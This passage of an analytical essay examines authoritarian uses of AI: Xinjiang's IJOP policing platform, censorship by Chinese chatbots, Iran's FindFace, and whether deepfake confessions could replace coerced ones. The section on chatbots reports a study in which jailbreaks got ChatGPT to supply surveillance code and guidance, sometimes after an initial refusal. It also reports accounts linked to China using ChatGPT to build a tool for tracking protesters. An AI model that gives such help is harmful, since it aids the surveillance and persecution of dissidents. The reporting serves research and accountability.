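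The junta has also filmed critics. In March 2025 it arrested two leaders of the journalists' association and a television reporter after a news conference about press freedom. On 2 April it released a video of the three men in camouflage, according to ADF (2025). Generative AI could have produced the same video, but it would have frightened other journalists much less if the men had been free.

Coercion continued after the AI videos multiplied that spring. Police took away the reporter Moussa Sareba in August 2025, days after a post on a Facebook page he helped run used the word "junta". CPJ's *Moussa Sareba* reports that his family and colleagues have had no proof of life since. By July 2026 the government had dissolved every political party and suspended or closed more than 1,100 organisations, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Burkina Faso*. Séré and Bayala were freed in the same period, but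 nothing connects their release to the videos. There is no sign that the videos reduced the junta's need for coercion, though without yearly figures for arrests and forced conscription, nobody can say whether it would have coerced even more people without them.

Repression seems to help the praise go unchallenged. Bilal Tairou, an African fact-checker, told New Lines that the videos were hard to debunk because many media outlets had closed or gone into exile and sources were often out of reach. People who share reports of jihadist attacks risk one to five years in prison for glorifying terrorism, according to AFP, so few will publicly contradict a video that shows Traoré winning the war.

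## AI surveillance in China and Iran

Police in China and Iran use AI mainly to find people, a task for classification software. Before an arrest, the state usually collects data, software flags someone in it, and an official checks the flag. Generative AI is used at only a few points, mostly to draft text or process files.

### From a phone call to a camp in Xinjiang

The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which a state-owned military contractor built for the police in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* reconstructs how it works from the phone app that officials use to communicate with the central system. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could study the app's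 forms and alerts but not the central system or its data.

Machines collect some of the data. Street cameras film people, and "wifi sniffers" log the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints scan identity cards, and some also read the identifiers of passing phones without their owners' knowledge. Petrol stations record who fills up which car. Officials collect much of the rest in person, and since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to people's homes. The app has fields for height, blood type, bank account, religious status and much else, and links everything to the person's national identity number. AI has a limited role at this step, recognising faces and number plates, which is a classification task.

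Much of the flagging appears to follow fixed rules of the form "if a, then b". If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform sends an officer an alert to investigate. It also sends alerts about people who use an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones have dropped off the network, who have stayed abroad "too long", or whose relatives have a new phone number. Such rules classify people as suspicious or not without learning from data, and a programmer could have written them decades ago. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced algorithms, but thought the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

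The officer receives each alert as an "investigative mission" and has to report back. If the alert is about high electricity use, the officer asks about it and picks a reason from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, and tools with no reasonable household use. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. The app also scores officials on how well they complete these tasks.

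When a checkpoint identifies somebody on a list, the app can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. People often learned that they were on a list only when an alarm went off. Police released a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, and he moved around freely for a week before he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. Officers told him that the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places.

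A leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang records some people going through all four steps. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes the entry for a woman it calls Ms T. In March 2017 she received four calls from a foreign number. The platform recorded their length to the second and flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Police questioned her about her sister, who lives abroad, and sent her to a camp. When researchers called the foreign number, the sister answered. She had heard through an intermediary that Ms T now worked in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The entry does not depend on what the sisters said to each other, so the authorities needed only telephone records and a rule about foreign numbers.

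### What officials did with the flags

From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform notified local authorities in southern Xinjiang of 24,412 suspicious people, according to an internal bulletin translated in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. "Education" meant the camps, where officials called detainees "students", as ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* explains. The authorities had therefore locked up 67% of those flagged. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials placed another 2,096 people under preventive surveillance and had not yet managed to detain 5,508.

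The Aksu list suggests that the platform did not pick out violent people. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse even those people of committing or planning violence. Most of them were relatives of someone else under suspicion. Other entries give reasons such as repeatedly switching off a phone or being born after the 1980s. The list covers only detainees, so it cannot show how many flagged people officials let go.

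One official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch how the checks changed over time. At first, the village committee and the police took away anyone an official marked as suspicious. Each area also had an arrest quota, so officers began detaining people almost at random, including drunkards and neighbours who argued, and accusing them of extremism. Later the officials grew tired and rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. The official said they could never have finished all the checks if they had done them seriously.

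If this account is typical, the human check failed both when officials detained people without good evidence and when they later cleared people without finding out what they had done. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

Careless checking also happens outside China. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared the Xinjiang platform with systems in Russia, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They found that human oversight can become meaningless when the people using a system do not comply with it, and that the features enabling abuse occur in democracies too. In Xinjiang, however, prosecutors and courts seem to have had no part in the detentions, so nobody outside the administration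 could overrule a bad decision.

### Censorship by software and by hand

Ryan and colleagues wrote their study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. They concentrate on systems that China expanded between 2023 and 2025, and rely heavily on tenders, company documents, job advertisements and state media. They acknowledge that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing, but they were able to test image censorship directly.

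Researchers asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each of about 200 images and explain its significance, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Of the images, 160 concerned 12 topics likely to trigger censorship, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the rest served as controls.

Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's international service, where error messages cited inappropriate content in the input or output. On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98% of the prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Alibaba's service therefore seems to have a filter that classifies pictures and answers, while the model itself has also learned to refuse some requests, especially in Chinese. The filter was crude enough to affect a control group consisting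 mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Qwen left 15% of these prompts unanswered on Alibaba's service and none on the American one.

Some models answered but gave an altered account. The researchers showed Baidu's Ernie a photograph of a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In English, Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group. In Simplified Chinese, it warned the user to resist infiltration by cults. In this case the generative model itself censors the answer, and a user who sees only one answer has no sign that anything is missing.

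Chinese social media platforms use software mostly to classify content. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance use it to screen posts, images and video, remove clear violations within seconds and rank doubtful material lower in feeds. They also sell such tools to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own users. Baidu's software sends borderline cases to human reviewers, whose decisions are then used to train it.

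Companies still need many of these reviewers because software misses satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for them. Employers asked for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, and most commonly offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly $420 to $840). The job includes reporting the software's mistakes, which helps automate the reviewers' own work.

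A company that blocks a post can also report the user to the police. Baidu says it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but a company could report political speech in the same way.

Automated censorship is weaker in the languages of some of the groups the authorities watch most closely. DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, so companies have little reason to build better models. The state is paying for the work instead. A national laboratory that opened at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023 is developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It plans to use them in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which would sort posts by topic and sentiment and warn officials about trends.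 The laboratory also plans to monitor speakers of these languages abroad.

Most of the minority-language tools are still in research, though ASPI says the government is already testing some. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to Huawei servers. The tender is evidence that a model existed, but not that police were using it. At least one company was still advertising for a human reviewer who could read both Tibetan and Uyghur.

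### Police, courts and prisons

The clearest cases of AI leading police to a person involve older technology for recognising faces and tracking phones. In late 2022, Chinese police visited people who had joined the protests against Covid restrictions and warned them not to do it again. Some of these people had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the scene, so police may have found them by tracking their phones.

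The evidence for newer systems ranges from examination by outsiders to a single sentence in a procurement tender. The table covers the main systems that Ryan and colleagues describe.

| System | What the AI does | Evidence that it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou police platform | Classifies: matches faces on camera to wanted people | A police newspaper reported in 2020 that officers arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes |
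| Video platform in Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai | Classifies: detects crowds and illegal parking | A 2023 tender required these functions |
| DeepSeek-R1 in Hangzhou's "City Brain" | Generative model that helps process city data | The city announced it in February 2025; its effect on policing is unknown |
| Shanghai's 206 System | Classifies: rates how dangerous a suspect is | Running since 2019; two academics had inside access |
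| Shanghai prosecutors' case system | Language models review evidence and recommend sentences | Official accounts describe a working system |
| Shenzhen judges' assistant | Generates draft judgments | The court announced it in 2024, at first for civil and commercial cases only |
| Panyu Prison roll call | Classifies: labels faces as angry | Reports say the prison introduced it |
| Fujian prison profiles | DeepSeek helps build profiles and predict behaviour | Officials said in March 2025 that they were building it |
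| Uyghur and Tibetan opinion platform | Classifies: sorts posts by topic and sentiment | A laboratory's research goal |

Prosecutors and judges use the 206 System, the best documented of the court systems, to help decide whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. The two academics found that decisions about arrest, bail and home surveillance drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy, so a defence lawyer cannot show that the system weighed something wrongly.

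Shanghai's newer case system also makes it harder for prosecutors to override some of its recommendations. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, or it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. A busy prosecutor can avoid this paperwork by accepting the recommendation.

The way software classifies prisoners can affect how guards treat them. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flags prisoners who appear angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. One vendor advertises software that scores prisoners on their "viciousness" and on how hard they would be to reform. An angry expression is weak evidence of what someone intends to do, and prisoners can hardly dispute their scores.

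### Chatbots that help build the tools

Generative AI can also help people build a classifier. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China, in a case it called "Peer Review". *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. They also had it analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests and draft promotional material, which described sending results to embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad. ChatGPT wrote code and text for the tool, which was itself meant to collect and sort posts. The promotional material is evidence of what the sellers offered, but not that the tool worked or that an embassy used it.

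Hussain then tested ChatGPT by sending it 110 prompts about surveillance through its ordinary website between March and May 2026. Of these, 55 described the task in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33. The other 55 used jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 40 succeeded. Some replies began with a refusal but still supplied instructions or working code. When asked in plain language about a hidden audio network in a flat, ChatGPT gave an answer covering microphones, power supply and encrypted transmission.

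These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain developed the prompts partly by seeing what worked in a pilot. The two sets of prompts also covered different tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks helped. Some requests, such as code for face recognition across several cameras, could also have a legitimate purpose. A national police force that contracts with large technology companies probably gains little from such answers. The answers would be more useful to a small supplier like the one in "Peer Review", or to a local official with no programmers.

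### Russian face recognition in Iran

Iran bought its most powerful known face-recognition software, FindFace, from the Russian company NtechLab. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts to trace the deal in *Eyes of Iran*, an investigation for Forbidden Stories, an organisation that continues the work of threatened journalists. In August 2019 NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up to install the software. Kama, another Iranian company, whose head belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, later took over the business. It sold licences through intermediaries, apparently to hide the real buyers. An internal Kama document confirms that Iranian security agencies used the software, and Abdelilah and Métézeau name the Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence among those involved.

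One of the contracts, from 2021, covered live recognition on 200 cameras for about €180,000, or about €900 per camera, with no time limit on the licence. The system could store 300 million "events", each a face the software had identified. An earlier contract, for about €80,000, covered recorded photographs and video. The software was meant to search 100 million faces in under three seconds.

FindFace also has a function called "interaction tracking", which records whom a person appears with. An operator can start from one face on a metro platform and compile a list of dozens of relatives or other contacts. These functions are all forms of classification, as are those in a promotional video from 2021, which shows the software circling each face in a Tehran metro station and estimating the person's age, gender and emotion.

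It is unknown how much the security forces used FindFace during the protests of January 2026. The Iranian cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi assumes it was operating, because the government needed every resource it had, but nobody could verify this inside the country. Searching recorded footage would suit such a crackdown, because police can film a crowd or download clips from social media, identify people later, and arrest them when the streets are quiet. After the American and Israeli attack at the end of February, the investigators could not tell how much of the camera network still worked.

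Iranian security forces also filmed protesters from the air and wanted others to know. The investigation includes a propaganda video in which the Seyyed al-Shohada Brigade, from Tehran Province, shows a drone filming protesters. It is unclear whether software could recognise anyone in the footage, because overhead cameras often capture little of a face.

Protesters behaved as if the cameras could identify them. In a video from Shirvan, in the north-east, a hooded man dressed in black climbs a pole and beats a surveillance camera until it falls to pieces, while the crowd below cheers. People in similar videos wore surgical masks, scarves or hoods. Breaking a camera doesn't delete recordings already on a server, and a passer-by's video of the attack could become evidence.

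A recording can also be dangerous without any AI. During the protests that began in 2022, a bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets. Security forces obtained the footage, and Mansur says this led them to his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, whom they tried to arrest at school. She was seriously injured while intelligence agents were chasing her, and still has neurological damage. It is unclear from the account whether software matched a face or somebody recognised him.

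### One million faces and 50 wanted people

Face-recognition software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. As with deepfake detectors, when the police scan a large crowd for a few people, most matches are false alarms even if the error rate is low.

If cameras scan a million people, 50 of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 people who are not wanted. If it also recognises 49 of the 50 wanted people, the police will receive about 1,049 alerts, of which fewer than one in 20 will be correct.

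NtechLab advertised that its software could identify a face with "98% probability". This might mean that the software recognises 98% of the people on a watchlist, but it does not show how often the software flags people who are not on it, which matters most here. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of passers-by, a million scans would produce about 20,000 false matches.

An error rate can also be per comparison rather than per person. If the wanted list has 50 faces, the software makes 50 comparisons for each passer-by. If each comparison has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match per person is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The cameras would then flag nearly 49,000 innocent people.

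The problem is similar when police have a photograph of an unknown protester and search a national database for the name. A search of 100 million faces with an error rate of one in a million per comparison would return about 100 wrong people. Investigators can narrow the list by age, home town or phone location. But if the protester wore a mask, the list may not include them, and one of the wrong people may live nearby.

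### Why a forced confession hides the mistake

A false face match does limited harm if somebody finds the error quickly. An officer may compare the pictures again, or the suspect may prove they were at work. Even where such checks exist, they can fail. Hussain mentions a Black man in the United States whom police arrested after an incorrect match. But a suspect with a lawyer and access to the press has some chance of getting the error recognised.

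Interrogators who can force a confession may never discover a false match, because the confession seems to confirm it. Suppose police question all 1,049 people from the example and 90% confess, whether or not they did anything. The files would then show 944 confirmed matches and an apparent accuracy of 90%, although the true figure was below 5%. Police who judged the software by these files would think it worked well. If they used the files to train the next version, the training data would label false matches as correct. In Prague, a forced statement had similarly confirmed the invented strike units.

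Courts do little to correct such errors. China's courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, according to prosecutors' figures that Ryan and colleagues cite, and convicted more than 99% of defendants. In Iran, judges can convict on a confession alone. A wrong match may even be useful to officials. It can help an officer meet an arrest quota, and a televised confession can still frighten viewers who do not know the speaker was somewhere else at the time.

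None of these investigations traces a forced confession to a false face match, so this is an argument about incentives. Governments also have some reasons to want accurate software, because an organiser it misses remains free and a thousand pointless interrogations take up a great deal of police time. But a police force that worries mainly about missing people will lower the match threshold and accept more false matches. It can reduce the extra work by checking less carefully, as officials in Xinjiang did when they recorded that villagers had been in the fields.

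Either way, the burden falls on the person the software flagged. The Aksu list includes a man whom officials sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated" and he needed further interrogation.

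## Could a fabricated confession replace a coerced one?

Surveillance software can lead police to a suspect, but getting a confession still takes an interrogation, sometimes months of it. Police could use a video generator to skip the interrogation and broadcast a confession the suspect never made. Whether a government would gain from this depends on why it wants the confession and how viewers respond once they know such videos are easy to make.

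### The case for skipping the interrogation

In Mind Matters' *Deep Fake Videos Can Upgrade Political Humiliation and Rule by Fear*, the lawyer Richard Stevens warned that deepfakes would make professional torturers unnecessary. Police would copy a victim's face, movements and voice, generate a tearful confession and make the person disappear, leaving no survivor to describe the method. Stevens also imagined governments using deepfakes to fake a prisoner's suicide so that nobody would search the camps. The opinion piece gives no example of a government doing any of this. An earlier version appeared in the *Epoch Times* in March 2024, so it may be the article Logan cited for the claim that China has already done such things.

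Past cases give the argument some support. Władysław Gomułka never stood trial because he refused to learn his part. Traicho Kostov disowned his confession in court, and Peter Humphrey did so after returning to Britain. A generated figure cannot refuse to cooperate or retract a confession, and it has no bruises for viewers to notice. It also takes only hours to make, whereas preparing some of the Slánský defendants took more than a year.

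Generative AI would also let authorities fabricate confessions from prisoners who refuse to confess under pressure. Safeguard Defenders' *The evolving nature of China’s public confessions* describes the trial of the Chinese activist Wu Gan, who refused to confess and, according to his lawyer, sarcastically thanked the court for his sentence. In the short clip that the authorities released, he stands in silence while the judges speak. With today's software, they could have made him appear to confess. They could do the same with an exile beyond their reach or a prisoner who has died.

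Written confessions are even easier to fake. In April 2018, Chinese police arrested several members of a WeChat group that raised money for political prisoners and their families. One of those arrested, the group's co-founder Dai Xiangnan, then sent the group a message admitting to illegal fundraising. Three more members sent similar messages over the following days. At least three of the four senders were in custody. An officer holding their phones could have typed the messages without asking them anything, and the other members had no obvious way to tell.

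### Do viewers believe a fabricated confession?

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested fabricated confessions directly. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute film that appeared to show a fictional local official, John Carter, being secretly filmed in a bar as he admitted to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor play the scene, others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face, and a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

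Some participants first read a warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The control group's average rating was −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Told that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actor | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

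Without a warning, the fabricated confession was about as convincing as the real performance. Telling viewers it was fake removed roughly 60% of its effect, but they still thought Carter was more likely to be guilty than the control group did. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning. The general warning also made people trust the real film less.

These were small groups of 34 to 48 people judging a fictional man. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, and some may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain some of the effect. Iranians who watch a neighbour's son confess know much more about him and about the people who filmed him.

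A newer study tested the effect of fabricated witness testimony. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake video in which a woman named a local politician as the driver. The video made them more likely to think he was guilty, and a warning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

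The researchers expected viewers to trust the woman less with an Indian accent than with a British one, but viewers found her slightly more reliable and less likely to be fake, possibly because flaws in synthetic speech are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. This matters for confessions because Chinese broadcasters have often used detainees to accuse other people, and synthetic witnesses might persuade viewers who do not know the witnesses.

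Video may not deceive people more often than other formats. According to PodSlice's *The Psychology of People*, a study in the *Journal of Politics* found that fabricated political material deceived 42% of people as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. Experts worry more about video than text. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 of them rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.19 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.57 for text, but these ratings measure concern rather than how often people are deceived. If the *Journal of Politics* result holds more widely, a government that only wants people to believe a false statement gains little from generating a video of someone saying it.

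Video may do more to change how people feel about the speaker. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which participants thought worse of politicians after watching deepfakes of them, even though many doubted the videos. Fact-checks made people believe the videos less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the hostility faded within a week, so a government that relied on fakes to disgrace a critic might have to keep making them.

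It is also unclear how much a confession adds once the public knows the charge. Pan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Disguised Repression*, told Chinese respondents that a court had sentenced an online critic to three years for spreading harmful information, evading tax or soliciting prostitutes. A randomly chosen half also learned that the critic had confessed. Learning this made no significant difference to their support for the critic or the arrest, their willingness to speak up for the critic, or their self-censorship. They only read about the confession, so a video of the critic weeping might have had more effect.

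The charge mattered more. Respondents were less willing to support a critic convicted of tax evasion or soliciting prostitutes than one convicted of a political offence. Without seeing any footage, 89% leaned towards believing that the critic was guilty. Pan and colleagues connect this to the high trust in courts that Chinese people report in surveys. They also argue that governments prefer to charge critics with real offences, because people may be able to disprove an invented one, for instance with security-camera footage. A confession that includes dates and places carries the same risk, whether it is fabricated or coerced. The NKVD discovered this when a coerced confession placed a defendant at a hotel that had already been demolished.

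### The closest known case

On 22 March 2024, an armed attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert hall near Moscow, killed at least 139 people. Within hours, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a clip in which Oleksiy Danilov, then Ukraine's top security official, appeared to say that it was "fun in Moscow today" and that he would like to arrange such fun more often. According to NewsGuard (2024), Russian state media cited the clip as evidence that Ukraine was behind the attack.

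BBC's *Moscow attack* found that the clip combined two interviews from the previous week and that AI had probably generated the voice. Coynash (2024) pointed out in *Russian propaganda TV broadcast deepfake video to blame Ukraine* that neither Danilov nor the two presenters in the clip had taken part in the programme it supposedly came from. It is still unclear who made the clip and whether NTV knew it was fake.

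This fits the definition of a fabricated confession, since a real person appears to admit responsibility for a crime. But Danilov was free and in a country at war with Russia, so no Russian interrogator could have obtained the statement that the fake gave Russian television on the night of the attack. Russia treated the men it had arrested for the shooting differently. They appeared in a Moscow court two days later with visible injuries, after Russian channels had circulated videos of their interrogations.

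No state is known to have broadcast a synthetic confession by a prisoner. Such a fake would be harder to expose than the Danilov clip, because the person best able to deny it would be in custody and there might be no public interviews to compare it with. A few may therefore have gone unnoticed. A government is less likely to have done this on a large scale, because released prisoners would eventually report that they had never made the recordings.

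### Who can deny it

A free person can answer a fake immediately. When a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022, he dismissed it as a "childish provocation". Clark and Lewandowsky call this a near miss, because the fake was poor and a better one would have been harder to dismiss. Denial does not always protect a reputation. According to CSIS, a candidate withdrew from Turkey's 2023 presidential election after an allegedly AI-generated sex tape circulated widely.

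A prisoner can deny a fabricated confession too, unless the state prevents it. Guards would have to keep her away from lawyers, relatives and other inmates for as long as the confession mattered, or frighten her into confirming it. The fake would spare her from memorising a script, and perhaps from the torture that went with it, but it would give the state a new reason to keep her isolated. Cambodia's practice of releasing people soon after they apologise would be very risky with fakes, because a prisoner who had never apologised could say so once released.

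### When nobody believes the words

The argument so far is based on the assumption that confessions work by persuading people. Several political scientists argue that propaganda can strengthen a government even when nobody believes it. Their theories are the most serious challenge to the idea that a fake confession has to be convincing.

Lisa Wedeen studied the cult of Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999). Official rhetoric included claims that no Syrian could take seriously, such as that Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist". Citizens had to act as if they believed these claims, whether or not they did. Each person who repeated them showed everyone else that the government could enforce obedience, and became slightly complicit in it.

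Haifeng Huang developed a related theory in "Propaganda as Signaling" (2015). A strong government can flood a country with dull propaganda and make people sit through it, which a weak one would struggle to do. People can therefore infer the government's strength from having to listen, whatever they think of the message.

Huang tested this theory on students taking compulsory political courses at a Chinese university. Only 8% said they studied for them at all actively, according to *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Abandoned Footnotes' review of Huang's paper. So how much students remembered probably depended more on how much they cared about their grades than on whether they liked the Communist Party. Students who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

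The reviewer wondered whether more capable students were simply better judges of the government's strength. A commenter who signed as "HF", apparently Huang, replied that the study had compared students of similar academic standing. That answers part of the objection, but students who pay attention in dull classes may also be more cautious in general.

An experiment in Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* gives stronger evidence. In April 2016, Huang randomly assigned some of 598 Chinese participants to see one of three crude pieces of propaganda: a gushing poem about Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking the outspoken property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely ridiculed television gala. On average, those who saw the propaganda thought worse of their country and government than the control group did, but they were also less willing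 to protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured what people said right after reading, which may not match what they would do. Huang also warned that such propaganda could harm a government in the long run, especially if its power weakened.

Carter and Carter compared more than 8 million newspaper articles from 59 countries for *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023). They found that autocrats who have to worry about elections try to persuade, and admit some bad news to seem credible. Autocrats who can rely entirely on repression publish absurdities instead. When citizens have to consume claims they all know to be false, each learns that the others also know what the government can do to them. In their formal model, absurd propaganda signals that the ruler does not need the public's support.

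Crude propaganda may work less well in a crisis. *Twisted Tongue* tested responses to propaganda in December 2022, while China was abandoning its Covid restrictions. It argues that protesters can use the government's own slogans to justify resisting local officials.

### Power over the audience and power over the prisoner

These theories suggest that even an obvious deepfake could be useful. If a government broadcast a clumsy synthetic confession on every channel and punished anyone who laughed, citizens would learn that they had to go along with it. On Carter and Carter's account, a more absurd fake might even work better.

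A coerced confession also shows power over the speaker. *The Indoctrination Dimension of Repression* (2023) interprets China's televised confessions as a display of the government's apparent ability to transform people. Even viewers who know that police wrote the script learn that a stubborn critic eventually read it. They would learn nothing about police power over critics from a video they knew was made with software, because someone with no power over the critic could have made it.

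The same problem arises if a confession is meant to signal strength, because such a signal works only if it is too difficult for the weak to copy. Abandoned Footnotes gives the example of Trajan's Column in Rome, which is 30 metres high and covered in carvings that nobody on the ground can make out. Its size showed the emperor's power even to people who could not follow the story. Breaking a well-known opponent is also difficult, because it takes police, a prison and time, and it may fail. A generated confession costs a few dollars a minute, so it is poor evidence that a regime has the means to do this.

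Silencing the opponent also matters because it helps hide how many people oppose the regime. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term preference falsification, used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People hid their opposition, so nobody knew how many others shared it, and many would protest only once enough others had started.

Suppose the first of five people is willing to protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on, so that all five end up protesting. If the police force the first to recant and stay at home, the second has nobody to join and none of them protests, although the other four have not changed their minds. A fake recantation would work only while the first person was out of sight, because if she were free, she could protest again the next morning.

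### What one video proves

Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that the state is holding a missing critic and has broken her. If this is true, there is a 0.6 probability that a confession video will appear. If it is false, because she is in hiding or has refused to give in, convincing fakes are rare and the probability is only 0.02. When a video appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the state has broken her:

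(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.97

If easily made fakes raise the 0.02 to 0.4, the same calculation gives only 60%. The table adds two cases and shows what the observer should think if no video appears.

| Chance of a video if she has not been broken | Belief after a video | Belief if no video appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

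In the last row, a video is equally likely either way, so an observer learns nothing from it. A government that often uses fakes therefore makes its real confessions less convincing too. But an occasional fake makes them only slightly less convincing, as the second row shows. The first few fakes would be especially effective, because viewers would still assume that such videos are nearly always real. Substitution may therefore work best for a government that rarely uses it and continues to coerce most of its prisoners.

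The state can restore belief by showing the prisoner in person. Suppose reporters who know her see her repeat the confession in court, and this is 30 times as likely if the state has broken her as if it has not. An observer who was 60% sure that the state had broken her would then be 98% sure. A family visit in which she confirms the confession might be 20 times as likely, which would make the observer 97% sure instead. These numbers are invented, but in either case the state has to hold her and be confident about what she will say. As fakes become more common, such proof becomes more valuable, and so does holding the real prisoner.

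### Comparing the uses

A fabricated confession would serve some of a government's purposes much better than others.

| Purpose | Would a fake serve? | What the state would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a court | Yes, if the judges don't question it | A defendant who cannot contest it in public |
| Persuading people that a plot existed | Often, at least at first | A way to suppress denials |
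| Frightening other critics | Partly | Arrests and punishments that people know are real |
| Discrediting a critic | For a time, mainly among strangers | The critic's silence |
| Justifying an execution | Yes | The prisoner |
| Bargaining with another government | Hardly | A living prisoner to hand over |

An Iranian court would probably accept a generated confession. But interrogators also want information, such as the names the NKVD used to find more people to arrest. A generated confession contains only what the police already know or have made up. It could still help them trick the prisoner's friends into real confessions, but only if those friends were also in custody.

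A fabricated confession looks most useful for discrediting a critic, since it only has to start a rumour, but governments can already discredit critics with a well-chosen charge. Pan and colleagues analysed more than 13 million posts on the Chinese platform Weibo that mentioned 28 critics arrested around 2013. After the arrests, the share of supportive posts fell from 40% to 28% for critics accused of non-political crimes and rose from 42% to 58% for those accused of political ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the charges may not explain the whole difference.

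A coerced confession also damages relationships in ways that would be hard to achieve with a fake. The Cambodian activists who apologised on camera really had given in, so no forensic test could restore their former colleagues' trust. Someone whose confession the police had faked could eventually explain this to friends, and might return to politics angrier than before.

A fabricated confession is least useful for bargaining. A foreign government that wants its citizen back will ask for a consular visit or a live call before it offers anything, and a state that has a video but not the person has nothing to exchange. A generated apology also would not bind a Cambodian prisoner to the ruling party.

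Governments could most easily substitute a fabricated confession for a coerced one when they execute the prisoner, because a dead prisoner cannot retract it. With a video generator, the Bulgarian government could have replaced Kostov's denial in the broadcast with fake footage of him begging for forgiveness. If a prisoner died under torture without agreeing to the script, the police could generate a calm confession and date it to the day before.

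## Does AI make authoritarian rule last longer?

An authoritarian government may be overthrown by its own officers or officials or by mass protests, or it may lose an election or a war. It may also break apart when its leader dies without an accepted successor. AI can help a ruler with only some of these dangers, and their relative importance depends on what researchers count.

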